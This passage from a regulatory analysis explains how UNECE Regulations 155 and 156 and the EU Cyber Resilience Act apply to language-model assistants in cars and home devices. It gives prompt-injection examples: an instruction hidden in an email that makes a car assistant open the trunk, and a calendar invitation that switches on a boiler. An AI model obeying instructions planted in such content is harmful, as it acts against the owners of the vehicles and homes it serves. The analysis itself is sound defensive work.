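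A small device could therefore enforce its own limits on actions and leave language checks to the cloud, where its language model usually runs anyway. The limits still work if the connection fails. A car that runs its own language model also needs a local check on what the model writes, unless its maker restricts the offline model to operating the car.

### What the law requires

Two United Nations regulations cover the security of vehicles. Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, and Regulation 156 requires one for managing software updates, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *UNECE WP.29 R155/R156*. Both came into force in January 2021. Matha's *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* (2026) says they became compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024, and that they apply even to the software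 that switches on a car's lamps. The carmaker's risk assessment has to include parts from suppliers, according to *New 2024 cybersecurity regulations for vehicles* by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, so an assistant bought from Amazon or Liquid AI is still covered.

The regulations predate language models in cars and set no standard for what an assistant may say, but they do require protection against attacks on a vehicle's functions. If an instruction hidden in an email made the assistant open the front trunk, that would very probably count as such an attack, so the carmaker should have to assess the risk and respond if it happens. Bad advice about using a jack would not count, and neither would a driver persuading the assistant to write something offensive.

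Regulation 156 also applies when a carmaker repairs a guard by updating software in the car. The carmaker must first establish whether the update affects any system that the authorities approved. This extra work is reasonable for software that can move a window. A guard in the cloud can change without an update to the car, so most of the procedure probably doesn't apply, even though the change may affect the same window. Neither regulation binds carmakers in the United States or Canada, which have not joined the underlying agreement. Mercedes has introduced its in-car language models first in North America.

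The Cyber Resilience Act covers speakers, refrigerators and most other connected products sold in the European Union, but not cars, which have their own approval rules. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

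The Act requires makers to fix weaknesses for a stated support period. Sorena AI gives the minimum as five years, or less if people are expected to use the product for a shorter time, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the duty as lasting for a product's "full operational lifecycle". The law expects longer support for products that last longer, so a refrigerator maker should not stop at five years. If it did, a refrigerator that lasted 12 years would go without security fixes for seven. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the maker would still have to report attacks during that time.

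Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from every requirement except reporting, unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. An update that gives an old speaker a language model and new control over the home might count as a substantial modification, depending on how much it changes the speaker's purpose or security risks.

Like the vehicle regulations, the Act is about security. It covers products and the cloud services they need in order to work. If a calendar invitation can switch on a boiler, the maker probably has a weakness to fix. But a speaker that gives dangerous medical advice to a user who asks for it can still meet every requirement of the Act. Neither the Act nor the vehicle regulations require a maker to install a guard model, measure how much harm it misses, or limit how many harmless requests it blocks.
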